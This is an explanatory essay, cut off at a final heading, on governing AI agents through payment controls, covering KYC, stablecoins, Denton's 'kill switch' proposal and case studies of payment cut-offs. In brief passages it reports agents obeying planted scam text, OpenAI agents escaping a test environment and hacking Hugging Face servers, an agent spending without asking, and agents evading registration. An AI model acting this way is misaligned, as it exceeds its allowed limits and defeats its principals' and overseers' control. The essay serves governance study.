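# Financial controls as a way to govern autonomous AI agents

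## How payments are tied to people, and how AI agents come to spend money

Financial controls are the duties and powers of banks, card companies and crypto exchanges to identify their customers, monitor payments, and refuse or freeze some of them. Governments created most of these controls to combat money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little or no approval of each step, and some agents have begun to buy things. Some writers on AI governance propose using the existing controls to keep every agent's money traceable to an accountable person, and to cut off agents that do harm.

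An agent normally has a principal, the person or company that it acts for and that is responsible for what it does. It also has an operator, who runs the agent and can stop it. Often one person is both, but when a shopper uses a technology company's hosted agent, the shopper is the principal and the company is the operator.

The agent's money reaches a seller over a payment rail, a system that moves money between accounts. Card networks, bank transfer systems and blockchains are all payment rails. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync without a bank as an intermediary. How tightly a payment is tied to a person depends a good deal on the rail.

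### The checks, and who writes them

The global standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that has no power to pass laws. FATF (2012) asks countries to implement its Recommendations through measures adapted to their own circumstances, so the rules that bind banks are national. Visa and Mastercard add private rules, which bind banks by contract. The banks bind shops in turn, so a shop can lose card access without breaking any law.

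Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are national laws that require financial firms to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. The identification step is called know your customer (KYC). Before providing service, the firm must establish who the customer is and verify it, usually with a passport or similar document if the customer is a person. Customer due diligence (CDD) includes KYC but also requires the firm to find the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. The firm must also understand what the account is for and keep checking that the customer uses it that way. For example, if a garden furniture business starts to receive forty transfers a night from strangers, the bank should ask why.

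When a payment looks suspicious, the firm files a suspicious-transaction report with its country's financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects these reports. The firm doesn't have to prove a crime, and the law generally forbids it from telling the customer about the report. Filing the report does not in itself stop the payment. In sanctions screening, the firm compares names, and in crypto also wallet addresses, with official lists of people and organisations that the law forbids it to deal with. A true match stops the payment, however small.

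The Travel Rule, which comes from FATF's Recommendation 16, requires financial firms to send details of the sender and the recipient along with a transfer. Strictly, the nickname applies only to the crypto version. FATF (2025) revised the recommendation in June 2025, with effect by the end of 2030. For cross-border payments of more than 1,000 dollars or euros between people, the message must include a name, an address and a date of birth. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the revision also requires the receiving bank to take steps to catch misdirected payments, for instance by comparing the recipient's name with the account number.

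Transfers well below the threshold, such as a $200 payment, need to carry much less information. FATF asks only for the names of the sender and recipient and their account numbers (or a reference number where there is no account), and nobody needs to verify these details unless they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. FATF (2026) put draft guidance on the revised rule out for consultation in June 2026.

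### Renting a server for $200 with a card

Suppose a freelance developer asks an agent to build and run a price-comparison website. Partway through the job the agent needs a server, finds a hosting company that rents one for $200, and pays with the developer's credit card.

The agent enters the card details at the hosting company's checkout. The company now has whatever name and billing address somebody typed in. It can refuse the order or send a payment request to the bank that handles its card payments. That bank has done due diligence on the hosting company but not on the developer. It can decline to pass on the payment, or stop serving the hosting company altogether.

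The request then goes to the card network, which uses the card number to route it to the bank that issued the card, without needing the cardholder's name. The network can also block a card or shut out a merchant under its own rules. The issuing bank comes last, and it is the party in this chain that has verified the developer's identity. It checks that the card is valid, that there is enough credit and that the purchase doesn't resemble fraud, and it approves or declines the request within a second or two.

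Card payments are also fairly easy to reverse. The hosting company can give a refund. Failing that, the developer can dispute the charge with the issuing bank, which can pull the money back through the card network weeks later. The merchant can contest this reversal, called a chargeback. Lack of authorisation is a standard ground for a chargeback, but it is harder to apply when the cardholder's own agent made the purchase. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that most payment regimes expect every payment order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised representative. The developer asked for a website but gave no instruction about this server.

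The Travel Rule barely applies to the purchase, because card payments for goods and services are exempt from its full requirements, as FATF confirmed in the 2025 revision. Mayer Brown read that revision as exempting such payments from the minimum-information duties altogether, but a year later FATF described a simplified regime for them. If the developer instead uses the card to top up a wallet and the agent pays from the wallet, the top-up falls under the full rules, which include a lighter tier for small sums.

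An ordinary card payment does not record that software made the purchase. If an AI agent rents a server with a person's card, the hosting company might detect the agent through its bot detection, but the issuing bank sees only its customer renting a server.

### The same server, paid for in stablecoin

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Generally, an issuer runs it and backs the tokens with dollars or government bonds. There were 259 stablecoins in circulation in mid-2025, and the total value of stablecoins had reached $316 billion by October 2025, according to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). Tokens backed by ordinary currency made up 95% of that value.

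People keep stablecoins in wallets. In the simplest case, a wallet is an address, which anyone can pay, and a private key, which signs payments out of it. In a custodial wallet, a firm holds the key for the customer. FATF calls such a firm a virtual asset service provider (VASP), a term that covers businesses that exchange, transfer or hold crypto for others, and its standards put VASPs under AML duties much like a bank's. In an unhosted wallet, the user holds the key directly, with no regulated firm in between. Anyone can create an unhosted wallet with a few lines of code, without getting approval or giving a name.

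Suppose the developer buys $200 of stablecoin at an exchange and sends it to an unhosted wallet that the agent can use. The exchange is an on-ramp, where ordinary money is converted into crypto (an off-ramp does the reverse). It has checked the developer's identity, can refuse the withdrawal, and has a record of the address it sent the tokens to. Later payments from the wallet may not involve any firm that knows the developer's name. If the tokens had instead come from another unhosted wallet, perhaps as payment for an earlier job, there wouldn't even be an exchange record.

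The agent now signs a transfer of 200 tokens to the hosting company's address. The computers that maintain the blockchain check the signature and the balance, but the transfer shows only two addresses and an amount. One of these computers can leave the transfer out, but another will usually include it.

FATF notes that a stablecoin's issuer can view every transfer of its token on a public blockchain and can program the token so that certain addresses cannot move it. But the issuer runs identity checks only on its direct customers, typically exchanges and institutions, who buy tokens from it or redeem them. Everyone else trades in what FATF calls the secondary market. The agent's wallet is in this market, so the issuer may know only its address.

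AML law does little to regulate the transfer itself. FATF's standards impose duties on intermediaries, not individuals, so apart from some obligations such as sanctions, they don't cover a payment from one unhosted wallet to another. A company that only supplies wallet software or a device for storing keys isn't a VASP. So if the hosting company takes the 200 tokens into its own unhosted wallet, no firm with AML duties handles the payment.

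If the hosting company receives its crypto through a VASP, the VASP has checked the company and must monitor incoming transfers. According to the industry body Cayman Finance (2026), stablecoin service providers in the Cayman Islands, for example, must carry out due diligence, monitor transactions, report suspicions and apply asset freezes, and the Travel Rule provisions there also deal with transfers from unhosted wallets.

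In its seventh update on crypto rules, FATF (2026) reports that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed Travel Rule legislation by July 2026, up from 73% the year before. Almost half of those with a law had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it. Without enforcement, the law is a weak guarantee that the names are actually sent with the payments.

The developer also cannot get the money back unless the hosting company chooses to return the tokens. The exchange cannot recall them, and there is no issuing bank to hear a dispute. A freeze by the token issuer stops the tokens from moving but does not by itself refund anyone.

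So the card payment needed its own approval from a bank that has the developer's identity on file. With the stablecoin, an exchange may have checked that identity once, at an earlier step, but it could not approve or block the $200 payment to the hosting company.

### How an agent gets the power to spend

A bank cannot run KYC checks on an AI agent as it would on a person, because the agent has no passport or legal standing of its own. An agent therefore spends through an account or card that someone has given it access to, or through a wallet that does not require anyone to be a customer.

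The crudest method is to give the agent the principal's credentials. The developer leaves a browser logged in with a saved card, or pastes the card number into the agent's instructions. This works at almost any shop, but the card's limit is the only limit on what the agent can spend. An agent that misreads a page, or obeys text a scammer planted there, can spend up to that limit. The developer's bank would have trouble telling these purchases from the developer's own.

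It is safer to give the agent a limited card, such as a virtual one with a $200 cap, or a payment token, which lets it charge a card without seeing the number. Davidovic and Tourpe report that the payment company Stripe and other firms have introduced versions of these tokens. They also describe the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard under which the principal signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy and on what conditions. The developer's mandate might cover one server, for up to $200, this month. The model can choose the server, but fixed rules decide whether the payment goes through, and they block anything outside the mandate before money moves. Visa and Mastercard add a register of agents and cryptographic signatures, which belong to a wider group of "know your agent" proposals.

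Crypto gives agents two more ways to spend money. The first is a custodial wallet, where a firm keeps the keys and the agent uses an access code to send it instructions. The firm knows who the principal is, if it has done its checks, and can refuse any payment.

The remaining option is a wallet whose key the agent holds. In practice, the key is stored in a file or in memory where the agent's software can read it, and whoever controls the machine can usually read it too. An agent with such a wallet can use x402, a standard that builds payment into ordinary web traffic. The agent requests a service, the hosting company's server answers with a "payment required" code and a price, and the agent signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request, without using a checkout page. Some newer wallets are small programs on the blockchain that can enforce a spending limit or a list of approved recipients,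 but only if the person who sets up the wallet chooses to include these controls.

As of late 2026, the payment industry has visibly focused on cards and tokens. In *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Shaffer (2025) reported that some of the biggest payment firms had already rolled out products for agents. By April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe could list several. OpenAI and Stripe had built a checkout inside ChatGPT, with a 4% fee on sales generated by an agent. Amazon's "Buy for Me" completed purchases on other companies' websites. Google let people buy from retailers such as Etsy and Wayfair without leaving its AI search, and Visa and Mastercard had their own agent programmes.

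That list is some months old and these products change quickly, so it is a rough guide to what was available in the autumn. It may also make the field look busier than it is. The same paper describes adoption as early and still limited, with people typically still reviewing and finalising the purchase. A product that works this way is closer to a shopping assistant with a pay button than to an agent that spends on its own.

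Agents probably use their principals' own credentials more often than any of these products, because any agent that can operate a browser can do so, but this leaves little trace to count. Wallets are also hard to count. The necessary technology already exists: x402 works with stablecoins, AP2 supports x402, and the main standard for programmable wallets dates from 2023. A firm that provides a custodial wallet has a record of the customer, but an agent-held wallet requires no product launch or sign-up, so nobody has a customer list to count from.

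## The argument for governing AI agents through their access to money

An AI agent that can rent one server can rent many more, as long as somebody keeps approving the payments. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Peter Denton (2025) proposed using that approval to control AI agents in general. Denton works in payments operations at the Bank of England and published the piece in September 2025 on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog. The blog carries a notice that its authors' views are not necessarily the Bank's, so the post does not indicate what the Bank plans to do.

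The post is short and informal, but its argument comes down to five steps:

1. Money makes an agent more capable. With it, an agent can hire people for tasks it can't do, rent computers to run more copies of itself, or buy advertising.
2. Payments are quantifiable. Each one has an amount, so a rule can set a limit.
3. Payments are also concentrated, detectable and excludable. Most of them pass through a small number of banks, card networks and payment companies, which can see them and refuse them.
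4. The authorities can therefore give agents access to money, watch how they use it, and withdraw it.
5. An agent without money cannot do much at scale, so withdrawing access works as a kill switch.

Denton doesn't expect financial controls to catch every agent. Anti-money-laundering rules and sanctions don't catch every criminal either, and Denton thinks the controls only need to create adequate friction.

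The claim that cutting off an agent's money would work as a kill switch is doubtful. Money may help an agent a great deal, but an agent without it may still be able to do harm. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026, escaped their test environment and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Pearson mentions no purchase that a bank could have declined.

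### The comparison with controls on computing power

Denton's four adjectives come from an older proposal about compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Denton applies the adjectives to payments, and they mostly fit.

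| Property | AI chips | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Training a large model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power | A bank sees the payments it handles, but often not whether an agent made them |
| Excludable | A supplier can refuse to hand over a physical chip | A bank can refuse a payment, but the customer may have an account elsewhere |
| Quantifiable | Computing power is easy to measure and report | Amounts are exact, but a small payment can lead to a lot of harm |
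| Concentrated | A few companies dominate chip design and manufacture | There are a few big card networks but thousands of banks |

The greatest difference is probably that small payments would be harder to exempt than small-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls, partly because monitoring it would threaten people's privacy. A payment threshold high enough to exempt ordinary shoppers would also exempt the agent's $200 payment for a server.

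AI governance proposals have also borrowed from financial regulation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes know-your-customer (KYC) checks for customers who want large amounts of cloud computing. They would have to verify their identity, document their intended AI projects and confirm that they comply with safety rules.

Controls on training also come early, so they can prevent someone from building a powerful model but do less about one that already exists. Denton wants a control for existing models and calls it "reversible unhobbling". "Unhobbling", a term from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, means improving a model after its training without much extra computing power, for instance by giving it better prompts or a web browser. Access to money is another such tool. Reversible unhobbling means granting these tools in a form that the authorities can take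 back, and also loosening the rules if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated.

However, only the access is reversible. If a bank cancels the agent's card in the evening, this does not undo what the agent's server did during the day.

### Denton's five tools

Denton imagines a two-tier financial system, in which people keep the freedom they have now and agents operate under tighter rules. The post lists five possible rules in a single sentence. They draw on Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, who looked beyond training agents to behave well and considered the systems around them. Denton doesn't work the rules out in detail, but for the freelance developer's agent they might look like this:

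- Wallet registration: the developer tells a regulator that an agent controls a certain wallet, and who is responsible for it.
- API management: an application programming interface (API) is the connection through which software sends instructions to a payment firm. The firm could give agents their own connection, with separate credentials, and close it if necessary.
- Caps and purpose limits: the agent may spend $200 a month, and only on web hosting.
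- Flagging: if the agent orders its fortieth server in one night, the payment waits until a person has looked at it.
- Pre-positioned denial of service: the authorities set up the power to cut agents off before an emergency, so that they don't have to invent it during one. (The cyberattack of the same name is unrelated.)

Denton leaves open who would hold these powers. A central bank might control the emergency cut-off where financial stability is at risk, consumer regulators might run the register, and industry standards could cover the API rules. The post also mentions a new authority for AI agents.

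Parts of this already exist as products. An AP2 mandate, for instance, is a cap with a purpose limit, though the principal chooses it and no regulator requires it. The voluntary products don't provide a way to recognise agents whose principals never signed up. The tools for agents only work if the payment firm knows it is dealing with an agent, and an agent that uses the developer's saved card would end up in the human tier. Pearson expects any law that separates agents from humans to be hard to enforce, partly because an agent could pay a person to open an account for it.

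*Beyond the Sum* (2025) calls for broader access, with wallets that let agents manage funds and transact without human involvement. But it also proposes building these wallets on existing payment systems, where processors can still comply with regulation and Denton's tools could be applied to the agents. Davidovic and Tourpe take a position in between. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, reports that their IMF note stops short of advocating widespread deployment and treats the matter as one of governance and system design.

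### Panopticons and chokepoints

The claim that payments are concentrated comes from political science. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies how governments exploit the networks that carry money and data. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to join the hub that everybody else uses. SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew from roughly 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

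Farrell and Newman describe two ways for a government to use such a hub. In the first, the panopticon effect, the government collects information that passes through the hub. They name it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch all the others. The government needs physical access to the hub or legal authority over it, as well as domestic laws that allow it to gather the data. FATF asked SWIFT for access to its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. This demand was especially hard for SWIFT to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia.

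In the chokepoint effect, the government cuts someone off from the hub or penalises them for using it. This works best where there are only one or two hubs, because with more, the target can switch to another. The government also needs authority over the hub and institutions that can make the hub comply. Where the hubs are spread over several countries, their governments may have to cooperate. In 2012, for example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU, under American pressure, prohibited it from serving them. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, and Farrell and Newman think the United States might have struggled to force this alone against united European opposition.

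A government can have the power to monitor a network without the power to cut others off from it. The United States gathered enormous amounts of data from internet companies and cables on its territory, but it largely refrained from using those companies and cables to cut other countries off. It had few legal means to make the companies do so, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

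Payment firms can cut off AI agents only if they can identify the agents' accounts. The EU could tell SWIFT which Iranian banks to disconnect, but nobody has a list of the accounts that agents use. A payment firm would first have to find them among those of its ordinary customers.

The aims also differ. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the practice in terms of a bargaining advantage, which fits the case of Iran, whose foreign minister made getting back into SWIFT a top priority in the nuclear talks. An AI agent whose card is blocked may have nothing to negotiate and nobody to negotiate with. The block still prevents the next card payment, but it might not change the agent's behaviour in any other way.

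A target can also leave the network. Farrell and Newman expected states under threat to look for alternatives, and mentioned Russia's reported interest in a blockchain payment system. Crypto is an obvious alternative for agents, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) warns of new kinds of harm from it. Denton replies that the on-ramps and off-ramps, where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money, remain chokepoints.

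### Finding the person and stopping the agent

People who want to govern AI agents through their access to money often don't separate two aims. One is to identify the person accountable for what an agent did, and the other is to stop the agent while it is still acting.

Finding the person behind an agent requires records, such as a verified name, a beneficial owner and a trail from the payment back to the account. The search can take weeks and still be useful. Stopping the agent requires a firm that can refuse the next payment, perhaps within seconds, but the firm doesn't need to know who the principal is. A stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet without knowing its owner's name, while the developer's bank knows who the developer is and still approves the payment for the server. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) treats agent identity and wallet authorisation as separate components of its framework.

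*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls tying an agent's actions to a human principal "thin identity" and compares it to know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The paper considers thin identity essential but insufficient, because principals often can't predict or supervise what their agents do. It argues that the law will also need to act on AI agents directly, just as it needs to be able to punish an employee who commits a murder that the employer neither encouraged nor could have prevented.

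Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It is meant to provide "thick identity", which means telling one agent from another by its lasting goals. Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, the threat of losing them should make the agents more careful. Denton's argument also starts from the premise that money is useful to agents, but Denton would restrict their access to it. Arbel and colleagues would instead let agents control assets so that courts have something to take away.

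Even thin identity is difficult to establish under current rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, notes that KYC and AML rules assume human account holders. If an agent controls an account and transacts independently, it is unclear who the customer is. Under one reading of the crypto rules, the company that runs the infrastructure is responsible for checks on all the agents on its platform. Regulators could then hold that company responsible, but it would still have to find out who the agents' principals are.

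### Four situations

How much either aim achieves depends on who is behind the agent. There are four main situations:

1. An agent with an identified, law-abiding principal. It does roughly what the principal asked, like the developer's agent.
2. An agent used by a criminal. Somebody runs it and wants the harm, or at least the profit from it.
3. An agent that exceeds its instructions under a known operator. The operator could stop it but may not have noticed.
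4. An agent that no one operates. It keeps running although the person who started it has died, disappeared or deliberately let it go.

If Denton is right, both aims should succeed when the principal is law-abiding. The bank knows the developer and can cancel the card, and the developer would probably register the agent's wallet if the law required it. But such a principal's agent does little that anyone needs to stop, and the main risk is that firms block too much. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. A former head of firmwide AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there are "no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent". A bank that can't tell good agents from bad ones may find it safest to refuse them all, including agents that customers have a right to use.

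A criminal won't register an agent honestly, so on this argument the controls would raise the criminal's costs and occasionally lead to an arrest. They should work about as well as they do against criminals who make their payments by hand. *SoK* warns that money launderers could pass funds through chains of agents to hide the beneficial owner. Arbel and colleagues add that starting another copy of an AI model is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. This makes agents hard to count, but it partly supports Denton, because copying an agent doesn't create a new bank account. If the criminal wants to use banks, somebody still has to open each account under a real or stolen name.

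When an agent exceeds its instructions, the answerable person is easy to find, and the priority is to stop the agent. Denton's example is a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a tip and a priority fee, without asking first. A $20 cap would have blocked the purchase. Flagging probably wouldn't have, since a $31 grocery order looks normal. On this argument, limits set in advance should help more than monitoring, at least until the agent does something that looks unusual to a bank. The operator, which was OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, can usually do more than the bank by shutting the agent down altogether.

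Knowing who operates an agent doesn't settle who pays for the damage it causes. Denton lists three candidates from legal scholarship: the person who deploys the agent, its developer, and the platform that hosts it. Developers seem unsure too. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an investor disclosure that a company may face claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

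If no one operates the agent, tracing may lead to a dead person or to nobody, and Denton's kill switch becomes much more important. Pearson calls agents without a reachable, accountable human "untethered". The term covers more than the fourth situation, since it also includes agents run through shell companies or from countries like North Korea, where somebody may well be in charge of the agent.

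Pearson considers a rule that would deny service to every agent that cannot show a registration. Pearson quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who compares this to maritime law, where a ship without a nationality is suspect for that reason alone. Pearson concedes that the rule would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. An agent with a reason to evade it could use stolen credentials, privately owned hardware or a provider that ignores the rules.

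The argument's more modest prediction, which seems easier to defend, is that an agent might accumulate money outside the regulated system but have trouble spending it. As Pearson notes, humans sell the computing power, hardware and energy that agents need, and they want to be paid in human money. If an agent has to buy these things through regulated firms, those firms can refuse it, but they have no such control over an agent that already has hardware and power or can steal them.

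Pearson would start with compute providers, which is probably right for an agent that no one operates. A hosting company can switch off a server today, which also stops the agent if it runs there, while a bank can only block the next month's rent for the server.

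## What happens when payment companies cut someone off

Denton's kill switch depends on banks and card networks refusing to deal with someone, which they have done many times before. Nearly everyone they cut off was trying to collect money, for instance by selling pills or asking for donations. The developer's agent is trying to spend money, $200 on a server, and the earlier cases are better evidence about cutting off sellers than about cutting off buyers.

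### How a merchant loses its card payments

A shop takes card payments through a merchant account at a bank, known as its acquiring bank. If Visa or Mastercard wants to cut off the shop, it presses the bank to close that account.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure for counterfeit goods. A brand owner buys something from the suspect website, and the payment record shows which bank holds the merchant's account. The brand owner then complains to the card network, which tells the bank to deal with the merchant. A bank that doesn't comply faces fines that grow with each round, and the network can eventually bar it from offering merchant accounts. NPR (2016) obtained an internal Visa document that listed fines starting at $5,000 and reaching up to $200,000 for repeat offenders.

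A single merchant is rarely worth that much trouble to a bank. The bank also has to cover chargebacks if the merchant disappears, so it treats some businesses, such as online pharmacies and pornography, as high-risk. Many banks refuse them. A processor that accepts them may charge 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%. Such processors also commonly hold back 10% of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a merchant accused of a crime can lose all the money held. Savage (2013), who worked on the same research, put profits in the spam business at 16.3% of revenue. At that margin, losing a tenth of six months' sales would take more than half of the profit from that period.

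Losing one account also makes it harder to get another. An acquiring bank that drops a merchant for fraud, excessive chargebacks or illegal sales must add the merchant to MATCH, a list run by Mastercard. Other banks must check the list before they accept a new merchant. An entry stays for five years and names the owners as well as the business, so registering a new company doesn't help them much. Banks can still accept a merchant on the list, but many won't.

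### What the spam studies found

The best figures on cut-offs come from research on junk email, which around 2010 mostly advertised products such as pills, fake watches and pirated software. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied which part of this business would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and sorted them into 45 sales programmes. A programme supplies the online shop, takes the payments and arranges delivery, while independent spammers advertise it for a commission. The researchers tried to buy from the programmes 120 times. Banks authorised 76 of the orders, and the card issuer's records identified the acquiring bank, which takes card payments for the seller, for each.

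The purchases went through only 13 acquiring banks. Weighted by spam volume, three of them served over 95% of the advertised goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan served more than 60%. These shares assume that each programme uses the same bank for all its websites, which was true of the purchases with two small exceptions. These banks are a chokepoint of the kind Farrell and Newman describe, because few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly take these merchants.

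The other parts of the business were easy to replace. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies. But a new merchant account took days or weeks, and the researchers found no one who would open one in under five days. Over another four months of purchases, many programmes changed banks, but only one bank appeared that wasn't already on the list.

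At that point nobody had measured what would happen if someone actually closed the accounts. *Priceless* did, with purchases from 40 programmes over two years. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded. Brand owners began a wave of complaints in November 2011, and the researchers obtained the details of about 170 complaints, including which accounts they concerned. In all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened the next time they ordered from the same programme:

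| Next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint about a pharmacy (32) | Complaint about a software seller (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 3 (9%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 25 (78%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 6 (38%) |

The complaints clearly made sellers switch banks, but it is less clear from these numbers whether they put any out of business. Pharmacies with a complaint were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop taking payments than sellers without one, and the software result is based on six accounts. The comparison also wasn't a controlled experiment, since the brand owners chose their targets and the researchers knew about only some of the complaints.

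The sellers' messages to each other are better evidence on software. In late November 2011 one programme announced that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, somebody wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed. McCoy and colleagues think this campaign worked because a big software company pursued every programme and then each new account. Even a bank that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to accept a customer whose account would be useless within weeks. The campaign against pharmacies was patchier, and the pharmacies were richer and more sophisticated.

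The pharmacies that survived found several ways round the complaints. Only a brand owner could complain about a fake, so some replaced Viagra with a generic version. Others disguised their sales. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business. In 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right code, but after Visa tightened its rules in 2011, almost 70% had a wrong one, such as the code for grocery shops. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Some sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin instead of cards, apparently without success.

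In 2016 McCoy told NPR about a similar problem with counterfeit luxury goods. He had traced 97% of the cases to three major Chinese banks. When the brands complained, the banks closed the accounts, but the sellers returned immediately, often with the same bank and web address. McCoy thought Visa couldn't push these banks too hard because they also did a lot of legitimate business and gave Visa access to a huge market.

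The complaints are now routine, and the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade group, runs a programme for them. On its *RogueBlock* page, the IACC claims over 5,000 closed merchant accounts, affecting more than 200,000 websites. The first figure counts closures, so a seller who reopened might be counted more than once. The abstract of a talk by McCoy (USENIX, 2016) describes "bullet-proof" card processing services that had become essential to such sellers.

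### Pressure from officials

A court or a government can order a bank to freeze an account, and the bank has to obey. Card companies can also drop a merchant under their own rules. There is a large grey area between the two, where an official with no power to order a cut-off urges a payment company to make one.

WikiLeaks, which published leaked American military and diplomatic documents, was an early example of an organization cut off by payment companies. Moneybookers closed its account in August 2010, less than a week after Pentagon officials publicly threatened reprisals. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa cut it off in December, days after it began to publish diplomatic cables. No court had ordered these cutoffs, and the US Treasury concluded in January 2011 that it had no grounds to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list. WikiLeaks claimed that the cutoffs cost it 95% of its revenue, but nobody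 has independently confirmed that figure. WikiLeaks kept operating, partly on savings, and began to accept Bitcoin in June 2011.

DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued its card acquirer, Valitor, for closing its account as part of the blockade. In July 2012 a Reykjavik court ordered Valitor to reopen the account, and Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the order in April 2013. In 2019 a court ordered Valitor to pay damages of about 1.2 billion Icelandic krónur, roughly $10 million. DataCell won because it had a contract with Valitor, and Valitor had no good reason to end it. In about the same period, Valitor had processed four of the *Priceless* test purchases from spam-advertised pharmacies.

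Officials can also put pressure on banks without naming any merchant. In 2013 the US Justice Department started Operation Choke Point, sending subpoenas to banks and payment processors to find those that handled payments for fraudulent businesses. By then the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included firearms sellers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. A bank could easily conclude that it was safer to drop all its payday lenders, including the lawful ones, and lenders complained that banks did so. It is hard to say how many lost their accounts for this reason, because banks seldom explain why they close an account. The regulator withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in August 2017, but resentment of it still contributed to the 2025 US order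 against "debanking".

The best-documented case of official pressure concerns Backpage, an American website for classified ads. In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), the trial court for the Northern District of Illinois found that the site's adult section overwhelmingly advertised prostitution, including that of minors. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had little chance of closing the section through the courts, because federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post. On 29 June 2015 he instead wrote to Visa and Mastercard, telling them to "cease and desist" and citing the federal money-laundering statute. Within two days both had cut off Backpage through its acquiring banks.

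Dart's letter was only part of the reason the card companies cut Backpage off. American Express had left the site's adult section in April. Mastercard had been discussing Backpage since March. After it passed its concerns to a bank in Liechtenstein, the bank decided on 23 June to close Backpage's account at the end of July. The letter brought the closure forward by a month. The trial judge doubted that any threat in the letter had caused the cut-off, and in August he refused to issue an injunction against Dart.

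An appeals court overruled him in November. Posner (2015), in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, wrote that the card companies had known for years what Backpage advertised but cut it off only when a sheriff hinted at prosecution. An official may try to persuade a company, Posner held, but may not threaten it to suppress lawful speech. The US Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2024 in a case about the National Rifle Association. Posner also explained that such large companies gave in to a county sheriff because their share of Backpage's money was tiny compared with what a prosecution or a scandal might cost them. Backpage's whole revenue in 2014 was $135 million, while Visa and Mastercard together took in over $22 billion.

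The injunction barred Sheriff Dart from making further threats, but it didn't require anyone to take Backpage back as a customer. At least one acquiring bank had asked in July whether it could do so. A Mastercard employee had suggested that Mastercard "hide behind" Dart's request.

Backpage made its ads free for a time, promoted Bitcoin and sold credits by post. Dart's office expected Backpage to run out of money, but it kept operating for almost three more years, until the Justice Department seized it in April 2018. In announcing guilty pleas by Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and several of its companies, the Justice Department (2018) explained how the site had survived. Ferrer admitted tricking card companies into believing the charges came from other websites, and moving money through accounts of companies with no visible connection to Backpage. Dart's lawyers argued in the *Sheriff's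 Combined Memorandum in Support of His Motion to Dismiss This Action* (Cook County Sheriff, 2018) that these dummy companies had let Backpage keep taking cards after July 2015.

People who really wanted to advertise could replace card payments without much difficulty. Michigan Public's *For Sex Industry, Bitcoin Steps In Where Credit Cards Fear To Tread* (2015) reported that some had switched to bitcoin by that December. Successor sites appeared after Backpage was seized. According to Bethencourt's *Backpage 'Successor' Laundered $21 Million Through Gift Cards and Bitcoin*, prosecutors alleged that the founder registered at least seven of the web addresses the day after the seizure and refused conventional online payments from the start, which would have left Visa and Mastercard with no payments to cut off.

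### The Canadian account freezes

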